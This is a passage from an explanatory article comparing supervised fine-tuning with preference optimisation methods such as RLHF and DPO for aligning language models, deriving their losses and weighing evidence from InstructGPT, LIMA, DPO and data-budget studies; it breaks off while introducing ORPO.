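# Supervised fine-tuning and preference optimisation in the alignment of generative models

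## What do the two methods learn from, and how?

A generative model acquires most of its abilities in pretraining. For a language model, this means predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one) across an enormous body of text. Llama 3, for example, was pretrained on more than 15 trillion tokens (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026, *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*). Pretraining produces a base model, which can continue almost any text plausibly, but nothing in its training favours a helpful continuation over an unhelpful one. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a misconception that half of all people hold. An assistant should be aware of the misconception, but nobody wants it to assert the misconception in half of its answers.

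Alignment training narrows this wide range of behaviour to the part that people want. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers collect good responses and train the model to reproduce them. Preference optimisation instead trains the model on judgements about which of two responses is better. Both methods adjust the policy, which is the model seen as a probability distribution π(y|x) over responses y to a prompt x. Developers commonly apply SFT before preference optimisation.

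Learning from comparisons came to language models from reinforcement learning, in which a system improves by trial and error against a numerical reward. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues wanted to train simulated robots and Atari players towards goals that are hard to write down as a reward. They showed people pairs of short clips, asked which was better and fitted a reward function to the answers. About an hour of human feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) applied the approach to summaries of Reddit posts. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues used it on GPT-3, then OpenAI's language model, across a broad mix of written instructions. Their pipeline had three stages: SFT, a reward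 model fitted to human rankings, and reinforcement learning against that reward model. They called the resulting models InstructGPT, and the approach is known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In 2023, Rafailov and colleagues showed how to train on comparisons directly, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. According to Lambert, in *Lecture 6* of his course on RLHF, many groups were then struggling to build open-source versions of RLHF, and most models that people called aligned had been through SFT alone.

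### One prompt, two kinds of data

Zeng and colleagues give the example of a student who asks how to respond to a professor's email about a late assignment. A demonstration for this prompt is a single good answer. Their demonstration advises the student to acknowledge the delay politely and explain it, and includes a draft that apologises, mentions unexpected challenges and promises the work by a new deadline. A preference pair adds a second answer, marked as rejected: "Just say you were busy and didn't have time."

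In this example the chosen response and the demonstration are the same text, but in practice they usually differ. Ouyang and colleagues employed about 40 contractors, who wrote their own responses for the demonstrations (the SFT set held about 13,000 prompts). For the comparisons (about 33,000 prompts), the contractors ranked outputs that models had already produced. They saw between four and nine outputs at a time, and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs. The chosen response in such a pair is only the better of two samples, so it may still be a mediocre answer.

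The two kinds of data also differ in how much information they carry and where they carry it. A demonstration of a hundred tokens supplies a target at each of a hundred positions. A comparison supplies at most one bit about two whole texts and doesn't show which sentence decided the preference, but unlike a demonstration, it includes an example of what to avoid. *Balancing the Budget* (Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter, 2025) describes a similar trade-off, in which demonstrations are expensive and slow to collect but give a direct signal of the desired behaviour, while comparisons may be easier to obtain but offer less direct supervision.

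The two methods also differ in who can supply the data. Someone who gives a demonstration must be able to do the task, whereas a judge only has to recognise when it has been done well. This difference was central to Christiano and colleagues' case for comparisons, since people cannot easily demonstrate how to move a robot that has many joints and a body unlike their own. However, the InstructGPT contractors agreed with one another on only about 73% of comparisons, so any method that learns from such labels has to allow for noise.

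### Imitation and the SFT loss

SFT raises the log-probability of the demonstrated responses. Its loss, averaged over prompts and responses drawn from the demonstrations D, is

L_SFT(π) = −E_(x,y)∼D [ log π(y|x) ]

A language model produces a response one token at a time, so log π(y|x) is the sum over positions t of log π(y_t | x, y_<t), where y_<t is the tokens before position t. If the model gives the demonstrated token a probability of 10%, that position adds about 2.3 to the loss; at 90% it adds about 0.1. Pretraining uses the same objective, but on the open internet instead of a small set of curated responses.

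Researchers in robotics and reinforcement learning have long called this procedure behaviour cloning. The situation is the prompt plus the tokens so far, the action is the next token, and the model learns to copy the expert's action in each situation without receiving a reward. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning*, point out that SFT inherits a known weakness of behaviour cloning. During training, the model always continues from a prefix that the expert wrote. In use, it continues from its own output, so an early mistake can lead to prefixes that no demonstration covers, where further mistakes are more likely. How serious this is for language remains an open question. Zeng and colleagues cite recent theory in which the policy that exactly minimises the loss stays close to the expert's performance even over long sequences, but they add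 that training a neural network does not guarantee reaching the exact minimum.

The loss depends only on the probability of the demonstrated text. It does not distinguish among the responses that lose probability in exchange, so a rude reply to the professor counts the same as a paraphrase that is as courteous as the demonstration. A lower loss does not necessarily mean a better model. Ouyang and colleagues found that their SFT models overfit after one pass through the data, measured by loss on held-out demonstrations, but human ratings kept improving with more passes.

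What SFT aims at becomes clearer with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one distribution lies from another:

KL(p‖q) = Σ_y p(y) log( p(y) / q(y) )

It is zero when p and q coincide and positive otherwise. Let π_E be the distribution from which the expert's responses come. For a given prompt,

KL(π_E‖π) = Σ_y π_E(y|x) log π_E(y|x) − Σ_y π_E(y|x) log π(y|x)

The first sum does not contain π, so training cannot change it. The second, with its minus sign, is the SFT loss for that prompt. Minimising the SFT loss therefore minimises the KL divergence from the expert's distribution to the model's. With a finite dataset, training fits the model to the collected demonstrations, which only approximate the expert's distribution.

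KL(p‖q) and KL(q‖p) are different quantities. When the target distribution comes first, the average is over the target's samples and the divergence is called the forward KL, which SFT minimises. When the model comes first, the average is over the model's own samples and the divergence is called the reverse KL. (Some texts use "forward" for the general formula, so the order of the arguments is a safer guide than the label.) The two directions penalise different mistakes. Minimising the forward KL requires only samples from the expert, while minimising the reverse KL requires fresh samples from the model and an estimate of how probable each would have been under the target, which demonstrations do not directly provide.

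### From comparisons to a score

To learn from preference pairs, one needs an account of how judgements arise. The usual choice is a model for paired comparisons that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It assumes that every response has a score, or reward, r(x,y), and that the probability of a judge preferring y₁ to y₂ is

P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ( r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

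Equal rewards give even odds. A reward gap of 1 gives the better response a 73% chance, a gap of 2 gives 88% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Christiano and colleagues compare the reward to an Elo rating in chess, where the difference between two players' points estimates how likely one is to beat the other. The Bradley–Terry formula also follows from a simple model of the judge, which Zeng and colleagues take from the economics of choice. The judge perceives each response's reward plus random noise and picks whichever seems higher. This gives the formula if the noise is independent and follows a Gumbel distribution, which has a bell-like shape.

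The model is convenient but simplifies a good deal. Because it gives each response a single score, it cannot represent circular preferences, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. It also pools the judges, so if half of them like brevity and half like detail, the fitted scores come out equal. And it implies that mistakes almost disappear once the gap in reward is wide enough. Christiano and colleagues instead built in a 10% chance that an answer was random, because real people misclick or lose attention at a steady rate.

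A reward model is a network that learns these scores. Ouyang and colleagues started from an SFT model, removed its final layer and trained it to output one number for a prompt and response. Writing y_w for the chosen response ("winner") and y_l for the rejected one ("loser"), the loss is

L_RM(r) = −E [ log σ( r(x,y_w) − r(x,y_l) ) ]

which is ordinary classification: the network learns to predict which response the judge picked. Only the difference between two rewards enters the formula. Adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a given prompt leaves all the predictions as they were, a small fact on which the derivation of DPO will turn.

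### Reward against distance

With a reward model in hand, RLHF trains the policy to maximise

E_(x∼D, y∼π) [ r(x,y) ] − β KL( π(·|x) ‖ π_ref(·|x) )

The first term is the average reward of the responses that the policy itself produces. The second is a penalty for moving away from a reference policy π_ref, a frozen copy of the model, usually taken after the SFT stage. The constant β sets the strength of the penalty. According to Rafailov and colleagues, the penalty keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate and preserves variety, since the first term alone would reward a policy for always giving the same high-scoring answer.

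Gradients cannot flow through the sampling of discrete tokens, so developers optimise this objective by reinforcement learning. The policy samples a response, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm shifts probability towards high-scoring responses. Ouyang and colleagues used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limits the size of each update.

The objective nevertheless has an exact solution on paper. The KL penalty is itself an average over the policy's own samples, so it can join the reward inside one expectation. Dividing by β and reversing the sign turns the maximisation into a minimisation of

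E_y∼π [ log( π(y|x) / ( π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) ) ) ]

This looks like a KL divergence from π to whatever stands in the denominator, except that the denominator does not sum to 1 over all responses. Dividing it by its own sum, Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β), makes it a proper distribution:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x,y)/β ) / Z(x)

The quantity to minimise is now KL(π‖π*) − log Z(x). Since Z(x) does not depend on π, the best policy is π* itself, where the divergence is zero. RLHF thus amounts to minimising a reverse KL to a target defined by the reward, whereas SFT minimises a forward KL to a target defined by the demonstrations.

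The formula for π* reweights the reference policy's responses according to their reward. Suppose the reference policy answers the student's question politely 20% of the time and curtly 80% of the time, and the polite answer has a reward of 2 and the curt one 0. With β = 1, the weights are 0.2 × e² ≈ 1.48 and 0.8, which makes the polite answer about 65% likely. With β = 0.5 its probability rises to 93%, while with β = 2 it reaches only 40%, so the curt answer remains more likely. A response with zero probability under the reference policy stays at zero whatever its reward, so RLHF in this idealised form can make the reference policy's occasional responses more common but cannot introduce new ones.

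### DPO in three steps

Knowing π* does not make it easy to use, because Z(x) is a sum over every possible response. Rafailov and colleagues found a way to avoid computing it. They first turned the formula for the optimum around, so that it gives the reward in terms of the policy:

r(x,y) = β log( π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β log Z(x)

They then substituted this expression into the Bradley–Terry model. Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so both rewards contain the same term β log Z(x), and it cancels when one is subtracted from the other:

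P(y_w preferred to y_l | x) = σ( β log( π*(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x) ) − β log( π*(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x) ) )

The last step replaces the unknown optimum π* with the policy π in training and maximises the likelihood of the recorded judgements. That gives the DPO loss:

L_DPO(π) = −E [ log σ( β log( π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x) ) − β log( π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x) ) ) ]

This is the reward-model loss with β log(π/π_ref) in place of the reward. This substitute is called the implicit reward, and it is the reward for which the current policy would be optimal. In the example of the student with β = 1, the probability of the polite answer rose from 20% to 65% and that of the curt one fell from 80% to 35%. The two log-ratios are about 1.18 and −0.82, and their difference is 2, exactly the gap in reward that produced the policy. At the start of training, the policy equals the reference, so every implicit reward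 is zero and each pair contributes log 2 to the loss. Training then widens the margin between the chosen and rejected responses, but the chosen response can still become less likely.

DPO is equivalent to RLHF in a limited sense. Rafailov and colleagues prove, under mild assumptions, that DPO's implicit reward can express any set of preferences that a Bradley–Terry reward model can, so the change of variables does not restrict which preferences DPO can represent. The proof does not establish that both methods will produce the same policy when a network is trained on a limited number of pairs. The methods also use data differently. Lambert describes DPO as stepping directly to the solution implied by a fixed dataset and a chosen β, while reinforcement learning updates the policy on freshly sampled batches.

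### Who generated the responses

Data are on-policy when the responses come from the current version of the model being trained, and off-policy when they come from any other source, such as a human writer, another model, or an earlier version of the same model. Online methods sample new responses during training, while offline methods use a fixed dataset.

SFT on human demonstrations is offline and off-policy. The reinforcement-learning stage of RLHF is online, and its responses are on-policy or very nearly so. The comparisons used to train the reward model can include responses from several sources. For InstructGPT, these came mostly from SFT models and partly from models already trained with PPO. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* mixed samples from the current policy with samples from the initial policy, human reference summaries and various baselines.

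Standard DPO is offline, and how far off-policy it is depends on the dataset. Rafailov and colleagues recommend sampling the pairs from the reference policy, so the data are on-policy at the first step and become more off-policy as training changes the policy. Practitioners often prefer to reuse a public dataset whose responses came from another model. Rafailov and colleagues had to do this for their dialogue experiment, which used 170,000 conversations between people and an assistant whose underlying model they could not identify. They first fine-tuned a model on the chosen responses and used the resulting model as the reference policy, so that it at least resembled the source of the data.

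An SFT model and an RLHF model therefore differ in the kind of data, the loss, and the source of the responses. If the RLHF model is better, any of these differences could be the cause.

| Method | Data | What the loss rewards | Source of the responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | Demonstrations | High probability of the demonstrated response | Experts or a stronger model |
| Winners-only fine-tuning | Preference pairs without the rejected half | High probability of the chosen response | Whichever models or people supplied the pairs |
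| DPO | Preference pairs | A wide margin between chosen and rejected | Usually the reference policy or other models, before training |
| RLHF, final stage | Prompts, plus a reward model fitted to preference pairs | High reward at a small distance from the reference policy | The policy itself, during training |

Rafailov and colleagues ran winners-only fine-tuning as a baseline, which helps to separate these factors. Comparing it with DPO on the same pairs keeps the source of the responses fixed while changing the loss and whether the rejected responses are used. Zeng and colleagues describe the opposite combination, SPIN (self-play fine-tuning), which starts from demonstrations alone but applies a DPO-type loss. For each prompt, SPIN samples a competing response from the current model and treats the demonstration as the winner.

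## Which produces better models in direct comparison?

Whether preference optimisation adds anything to SFT is a separate question from whether it can replace SFT. To test the first, researchers train an SFT model further on preference comparisons and see whether it improves. To test the second, they have to start both methods from the same base model. Most of the well-known experiments address only the first question. Wang and Ge (2026), in *Align Generative Artificial Intelligence with Human Preferences*, write that models with SFT alone consistently fall short of models with preference training, and they cite the InstructGPT and DPO papers among their evidence. The preference-trained models in both papers had already been through SFT, so those results don't show that preference optimisation can replace it.

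Even on the first question, a better score after preference optimisation may be due to the extra human labour and computation that this second stage usually involves, rather than to comparisons being the better kind of data. A strict test would require putting the same resources into further demonstrations.

### Preference training on top of SFT

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* compared the two methods on Reddit posts whose writers had added a short summary (a "TL;DR", for "too long; didn't read"). After filtering, the researchers had about 123,000 posts with summaries of 24 to 48 tokens. They fine-tuned GPT-3-style models on these summaries, then trained them further with PPO against a reward model fitted to about 65,000 human comparisons. Labellers compared each model's summaries with the ones the Reddit users had written. They preferred the summaries of an RLHF model with 1.3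 billion parameters 61% of the time, and those of an SFT model ten times as large 43% of the time.

A score of 43% means that SFT's summaries were slightly worse than the ones it had learned to imitate. When labellers rated overall quality from 1 to 7, SFT roughly matched the quality of its training data and RLHF exceeded it. Labellers gave the top mark to 20% of the summaries from a 6.7-billion-parameter SFT model, 23% of the Reddit users' own summaries, and 45% of the summaries from an RLHF model of the same size.

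However, the demonstrations came from Reddit users with little moderation, whereas the comparisons took thousands of hours from paid labellers whom the researchers trained and monitored. In an appendix, the researchers concede that a fair comparison would have required spending as much labeller time on high-quality demonstrations, which they considered too expensive. RLHF may have won because comparisons are more useful than demonstrations or because the labellers had higher standards than Reddit users, and the experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

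The RLHF models also gained from writing longer summaries, which can cover more of the post. When the researchers controlled for length, the 6.7-billion-parameter model's score against the Reddit summaries fell by about 5 points, to around 65%. Length accounted for about a third of its lead over the SFT model of the same size. Some of this bias towards longer summaries may have come from the reward model. The researchers asked labellers to improve summaries with small edits and checked whether the reward model preferred the edited versions. When the edit shortened the summary, the reward model preferred the edited version 62.6% of the time, compared with 76.4% for human judges.

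Ouyang and colleagues compared SFT and RLHF at equal size and on a much wider range of tasks. Their contractors preferred the outputs of the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the 175-billion-parameter SFT model about 73% of the time, with an error margin of 2 points. (The paper's most famous result, that contractors preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to the original GPT-3, doesn't help here, because GPT-3 had received neither kind of training.)

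This result is more convincing than the one on summaries for several reasons. The contractors wrote the demonstrations themselves, which removes the gap in standards between Reddit users and labellers. The test prompts came from customers whose prompts the researchers had not used in training. A second group of contractors, who had supplied no training data, ranked the models similarly, so the preference for RLHF is unlikely to reflect only the first group's tastes. The SFT baseline was also strong. Ouyang and colleagues chose among versions of it by reward-model score, so it had already benefited a little from the preference data.

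The RLHF model still received more data and computation than the SFT model. Besides the demonstrations, its training used the contractors' rankings and another 31,000 prompts for the reinforcement-learning stage. It took 60 petaflop/s-days (a unit of computation), against 4.9 for the SFT model. Both figures are small compared with the 3,640 used to pretrain GPT-3, so the difference in computation is perhaps less worrying than the difference in data.

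Ouyang and colleagues also tried SFT on far larger datasets, but this did not close the gap. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on FLAN and T0, two public collections of language tasks phrased as instructions, using about a million examples from each. These models won less than 30% of the time against the SFT baseline, which had learned from 13,000 prompts. The researchers point out that such collections consist largely of classification and question answering, which are easy to score automatically but made up only about 18% of what their customers wanted. Open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. The number of examples is therefore a poor measure of how much a dataset helps SFT. It remains unknown how well SFT would have done with contractor-written demonstrations for the 33,000 ranked prompts. The next section discusses studies that come closer to an answer by dividing a fixed annotation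 budget between the two methods.

### The same pairs without the rejected half

Rafailov and colleagues addressed part of this problem by training both kinds of model on the same preference pairs. For summarisation, they further trained one SFT model, based on the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J, with DPO, PPO or winners-only fine-tuning. GPT-4 then compared the resulting models' summaries with those written by Reddit users. DPO won about 61% of the time and PPO 57%, while winners-only fine-tuning did not significantly improve on the SFT model. Because all three methods used the same SFT model and labelled pairs, the extra human labour cannot by itself explain why DPO did better.

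It would be a mistake, though, to read this as a defeat for good demonstrations. The chosen responses in these pairs came from models much like the SFT model that Rafailov and colleagues were trying to improve. A short calculation shows how little a model can gain by copying them. If both responses in a pair come independently from a policy π, then the probability that the winner is a particular response y is

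P(winner = y) = 2 · π(y|x) · P(y beats another sample from π)

The last factor is at most 1, so even perfect imitation of the winners cannot more than double the probability of any response. In the earlier example of the student's email, the reference policy answered politely 20% of the time, and the reward gap of 2 meant that the judge preferred a polite answer to a curt one 88% of the time. Fine-tuning only on the winners of such pairs would raise the share of polite answers to about 32%, whereas the optimum of the DPO objective with β = 1 is 65%. The limit does not apply to fine-tuning on an expert's demonstrations, which could all be polite.

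Rafailov and colleagues also compared GPT-4's judgements with human ones, and the results suggest caution about the size of such gaps. When simply told to pick the better summary, GPT-4 chose longer and more repetitive summaries than people did, so the researchers also used an instruction that asked which summary was more concise. Human judges preferred the SFT model to PPO at its best setting 43% of the time. GPT-4 gave PPO a considerably larger lead, preferring SFT 27% of the time with the simple instruction and 32% with the other. The human figure comes from a sample of only 122 and has a margin of error of roughly 9 points either way, so it does not rule out a tie.

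In the comparison between DPO and PPO, the winner depended on the judge. People preferred DPO 58% of the time, while GPT-4 with the simple instruction chose it 47% of the time. GPT-4's choices matched individual human judgements about as often as people agreed with one another, but a consistent bias in the remaining cases could still shift the total.

A method may also score poorly because of its sampling settings or implementation. PPO's results depended heavily on temperature, which controls the randomness in choosing each token, and at high temperatures they could fall to the level of the untrained GPT-J model. In the dialogue experiment, Rafailov and colleagues also tried a public model that other developers had trained with PPO on the same data. They could find no prompt or temperature at which it beat Pythia, the 2.8-billion-parameter base model they used for their own training.

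### LIMA and the claim about surface form

If SFT did worse on Reddit because the demonstrations were mediocre, better ones might let it match preference training. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned LLaMA, a language model with 65 billion parameters, on 1,000 carefully chosen demonstrations and no preference data. Three quarters of the examples came from community sites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow. The researchers wrote most of the others themselves, in the uniform tone of a helpful assistant.

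Crowd workers compared LIMA's responses to 300 test prompts with those of several commercial systems. They judged LIMA's response equal or better in 43% of cases against GPT-4, 46% against Anthropic's Claude, 58% against Google's Bard and 65% against DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF.

Zhou and colleagues took these results as support for their superficial alignment hypothesis. On this view, a model acquires its knowledge and capabilities almost entirely in pretraining, and alignment only teaches it which formats to use when it responds to users. A format is easy to learn, so a small number of good examples should be enough.

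Two further experiments fit the hypothesis well. In the first, Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned smaller models, with 7 billion parameters, on different selections of data and had ChatGPT grade the answers from 1 to 6. Increasing the number of Stack Exchange examples up to sixteenfold made no clear difference, but filtering the examples for quality, with their number held at 2,000, raised the score by half a point. The second experiment tested conversation. The 1,000 demonstrations contained only single exchanges, and the model failed to follow a prompt within three exchanges in 6 out of 10 test conversations. Adding just 30 dialogues raised the share of excellent replies from 45% to 76%. Thirty dialogues can hardly teach a model to converse from nothing, so they more plausibly brought out an ability it already had.

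However, LIMA is weak evidence against preference training. The headline percentages count ties in its favour, and crowd workers still found GPT-4's response strictly better in 57% of cases. More importantly, DaVinci003, Bard, Claude and GPT-4 all had different base models from LIMA, so LIMA's win over DaVinci003 may be partly due to its own base model, LLaMA. The only comparison model with the same base was a version of Alpaca, fine-tuned on 52,000 demonstrations. LIMA beat it, but both models were trained with SFT alone, so that result compares two datasets. The missing experiment is simply to train LIMA further on preference pairs and see whether it improves.

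Average preference on ordinary prompts can also hide important failures. Only 13 of LIMA's training examples dealt with harmful or toxic requests. The model responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive test prompts, but to only 6 of the 10 that had malicious intent. Zhou and colleagues say that LIMA is less robust than commercial products, since an unlucky sample or an adversarial prompt can often produce a weak response.

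The hypothesis could also be true without favouring SFT. If alignment mostly means selecting among things the model can already do, both SFT and RLHF do this, and it remains open which does it better.

Later work has supported the claim for style more than for reasoning. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) reviews several follow-ups. One compared the most probable next tokens of base models with those of their chat-tuned versions. Another examined which prompt cues are enough to align a base model without training, and found that the remaining gaps were in reasoning. The review concludes that much of the difference between base and aligned models lies in a small set of stylistic tokens, which a short prompt or carefully chosen data can shift. It also presents its own evidence that reasoning abilities may be less superficial than the earlier findings implied. LIMA's test prompts,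 which included requests for advice, recipes and stories, did little to test reasoning.

### Recent comparisons

Jiang and colleagues wrote in 2026 that a systematic comparison of the SFT and reinforcement-learning stages was still missing. *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* (Feng and Yang, 2026) compares SFT and DPO in a controlled experiment, but it uses the 124-million-parameter GPT-2, which is less than a thousandth of the size of the largest InstructGPT model.

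The main task was to decide whether two Quora questions mean the same thing, with about 283,000 labelled pairs for training. SFT trained the model to produce the correct label. DPO used the correct label as the chosen response and the wrong label as the rejected one, so both methods had the same information. The best accuracy on held-out development data was 89.87% for SFT alone and 90.05% for SFT followed by DPO.

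That is a gain of 0.18 points from a single run of each method, and Feng and Yang do not claim that it is statistically significant. Their search for good DPO settings gives another reason for doubt, because runs from the same SFT model with three values of β reached between 89.69% and 89.75%, slightly below the SFT model's own accuracy. Other choices mattered more than the preference stage. Updating all of the model's parameters, instead of training a small add-on with LoRA, raised accuracy by more than a point. Increasing the training data a hundredfold raised it from 78.7% to 88.7%.

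The second task was to continue a Shakespeare sonnet from its first three lines. The training set held 131 poems. Each preference pair used Shakespeare's continuation as the chosen response and the model's attempt as the rejected one. DPO improved the score by 0.19 points in one design and 0.28 in another, but scores from repeated sampling of the SFT model alone had a standard deviation of 0.28. A third design had the most pairs, 325, but they came from only 65 poems and brought no gain.

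The measure in this task also favours imitation, because it counts how many short character sequences a continuation shares with Shakespeare's text. SFT trains the model to give that text a high probability. A good original continuation would score badly, though human judges would have allowed for it, and preference training normally aims at human judgements of quality.

For these reasons, the study provides very little evidence about large models. Preference optimisation shifts probability towards a model's better responses, and GPT-2 produces few good sonnets. The example that Feng and Yang print drifts off its subject and includes lines that barely make sense. They limit their conclusion to small models with modest data, and suggest that preference tuning may need greater scale to become effective. The large gain that Ouyang and colleagues found at 175 billion parameters is compatible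 with that suggestion but doesn't test it, because the task, the data and the judges all changed along with model size.

Wang and Ge's own experiment, on replies to hotel reviews, also keeps the prompts and the good responses constant. They first fine-tuned an open model on hotel managers' replies, then used the same replies as the chosen responses and had GPT-4 produce worse ones as the rejected responses. They report a 17.0% improvement over the best competing method on one automatic measure. But their method also adds facts from the manager's reply to the prompt, presents the pairs in order of difficulty and replaces DPO's usual constraint on straying from the reference policy. The improvement is the result of the whole method, and part of it may come from GPT-4's contribution to the rejected replies.

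The table lists what separated the two sides of each main comparison, apart from the training objective.

| Comparison | Base model | Other differences | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Learning to summarize from human feedback*: RLHF against SFT | Same family, at several sizes | Trained labellers for RLHF, Reddit users for SFT; longer RLHF summaries | Paid labellers |
| Ouyang and colleagues: RLHF against SFT | Same | More prompts, labour and computation for RLHF | Contractors, including some who supplied no training data |
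| Rafailov and colleagues: DPO against winners-only fine-tuning | Same, after the same SFT | Rejected responses for DPO only | GPT-4, with a human check on other pairings |
| Zhou and colleagues: LIMA against DaVinci003 | Different | Different data and developers | Crowd workers and GPT-4 |
| Feng and Yang: SFT then DPO against SFT | Same | Up to six further passes through the data for DPO | Correct labels; overlap with Shakespeare |

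### Can preference optimisation replace SFT?

Feng and Yang also ran DPO directly on the base model for the Quora task, without SFT, and it reached 89.46%, 0.41 points below SFT. They attribute this result to the task, in which the preference signal closely resembles the supervised one, so it may not show that preference optimisation can replace SFT in general. A little algebra shows how close the two signals are.

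There are only two possible answers, so their probabilities add up to 1. Let z be the log-probability of the correct label minus that of the wrong one. The probability of the correct label is then σ(z), and the SFT loss is −log σ(z). Feng and Yang write their DPO loss without the reference policy, as −log σ(βz). The two losses therefore differ only in the constant β, which Feng and Yang set to 0.2. Both push z upwards on every example, and the rejected label adds no information, because ruling out one of two answers is the same as giving the other. One would therefore expect near-equal accuracy.

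Open-ended writing is different, because a prompt has an enormous number of possible responses and a comparison covers only two. Suppose that a base model gives a good answer to the student's question once in a thousand attempts. If developers sample two responses and ask a judge to compare them, only about one pair in 500 will contain a good answer. In the other pairs, the judge chooses between two bad ones. Preference optimisation could in principle make the good answer common, but it would need a great many comparisons to find an answer that a single demonstration could supply.

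Developers can avoid this difficulty by taking the pairs from a better model, but then the chosen responses are in effect demonstrations. Rafailov and colleagues did something similar in their dialogue experiment. They first fine-tuned Pythia on only the chosen responses, then applied DPO, and the resulting model produced replies that GPT-4 preferred to the chosen responses in the test data. The experiment therefore shows that DPO can improve on imitation of the chosen responses, but leaves open how it would have done without the first stage.

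The InstructGPT results also leave open whether RLHF could work without demonstrations, because RLHF started from an SFT model and most of the ranked responses came from SFT models. To test this, Ouyang and colleagues would have had to collect new comparisons between outputs of the base model.

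## How are the two combined, and how should a budget be split?

The mathematics of preference optimisation doesn't require SFT to come first. The DPO loss accepts any reference policy, including the base model. In an explainer on how the two methods fit together, Sebastian Raschka gives practical reasons for doing SFT first. An SFT model already follows the chat format, so developers don't have to use comparisons to teach that format. It can also generate the response pairs, which tend to be close enough in quality to teach fine distinctions. It is a sensible reference policy, since a base model's behaviour is rarely worth staying close to. It also gives developers a baseline for measuring what preference training improves and what it damages.

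Raschka would add preference training as a second stage only to fix a measured failure that preference pairs capture well. Demonstrations that consistently use short paragraphs or a professional tone can teach these habits without it.

These reasons explain the order of the stages but not how much to spend on each. A developer with a fixed budget has to divide it between demonstrations and comparisons, and might do best to buy only one of them.

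### Five ways to divide the same budget

Raghavendra and colleagues studied this choice in more than 1,000 training runs. They mainly used Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B as base models, and repeated the experiments on smaller models from both families. Each run trained a model for one task: summarising Reddit posts, giving helpful replies, following precise instructions or solving grade-school maths problems. The budgets ranged from 100 to 20,000 examples. The researchers allocated 100%, 75%, 50%, 25% or none of each budget to demonstrations for SFT, and the rest to preference pairs for DPO. They counted each demonstration and each pair as one example, so the main results assume that the two cost the same.

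The researchers took some care to make the two kinds of data comparable. Within each task, both kinds came from people or both came from models, and no prompt appeared in both stages. In the helpfulness task, both came from collections of rated responses. The best-rated response to a prompt served either as a demonstration or as the chosen response in a pair, with the worst-rated response as the rejected one. The summarisation task, however, used the Reddit summaries and comparisons from *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, so its two kinds of data reflect the different standards of Reddit users and paid labellers.

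Raghavendra and colleagues found that pure SFT gave the best results below about 1,000 examples. With larger budgets, a mixture of SFT and preference data did better, often with preference pairs making up most of the examples. The pattern was similar when they replaced DPO with KTO, a method that learns from responses marked as good or bad. In maths, though, even the best mixture was only modestly better than SFT alone.

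In their most striking comparison, Raghavendra and colleagues found that models trained on 5,000 examples with a 25% SFT share performed about as well on summarisation, helpfulness and maths as models trained on 20,000 with a 75% share. They take this as evidence that a good split can save a great deal of data. But the larger budget had more of both kinds of data (15,000 demonstrations and 5,000 preference pairs, compared with 1,250 and 3,750), so the extra data brought no visible benefit. Too many demonstrations may make a model a worse starting point for DPO. Alternatively, performance may have already levelled off at 5,000 examples, in which case the split may matter less than the comparison suggests.

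### The cold start

Raghavendra and colleagues also tested preference training without any SFT, which the InstructGPT work had not done. Applying DPO directly to base models with 1 or 3 billion parameters brought little or no improvement on any task. With 8 billion parameters, summarisation and instruction following improved once there was enough data, but maths improved only modestly. They call this difficulty in training without SFT the cold-start problem.

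A small number of demonstrations largely solved the problem. The researchers held the total at 10,000 examples and used 1,000, 100 or none of them for SFT. They report that using under 10% of the examples for SFT can improve results on GSM8K, a test of grade-school maths problems, by 15–20%. Adding demonstrations improved instruction following more gradually.

The researchers read 50 responses from each model to find out what had gone wrong in maths. The base model often gave only a short answer, even though the instructions asked for numbered steps. After DPO on 10,000 pairs, it wrote out steps more often but did not learn the exact format, and its accuracy hardly improved. In one printed example, which asks for the price of a pair of boots, the model repeats the same wrong line about the total cost five times. Average response length rose from 289 characters in the base model to 568 after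 DPO, compared with 457 in the training data. A model trained on 1,000 demonstrations and then 9,000 pairs averaged 446 characters and kept to the format.

Raghavendra and colleagues attribute the weak maths results to DPO's penalty for moving away from the reference policy, because step-by-step solutions are far from what the base model usually writes. Lowering β, which weakens the penalty, improved the results only slightly, so the penalty is probably not the whole explanation.

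Another likely cause is how the maths pairs were built. Both responses in each pair came from a Llama model that had already learned from 1,000 demonstrations, so most of them presumably followed the step-by-step format, whether or not the answer was right. Comparing two such solutions teaches the base model little about the format, which is what it lacked. DPO can widen the margin between them without making either likely, whereas SFT directly raises the probability of every token in a well-formatted solution.

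The origin of the pairs also means that the runs without SFT were not entirely free of demonstrations, since the researchers had needed 1,000 of them to produce the pairs. The experiment is good evidence against skipping SFT when the pairs come from another model and the task needs an unfamiliar format. It doesn't test what would happen with comparisons between the base model's own outputs. (The section on priors takes up the theory of why a weak starting model limits later training.)

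Some methods avoid having to choose an order by merging the two stages. The best known is ORPO (odds ratio preference optimisation), which Hong, Lee and Thorne proposed in 2024. Its loss is the SFT loss on the chosen response plus a weighted second term:

L_ORPO = L_SFT + λ · L_OR, where L_OR = −log σ( log( odds(y_w|x) / odds(y_l|x) ) )

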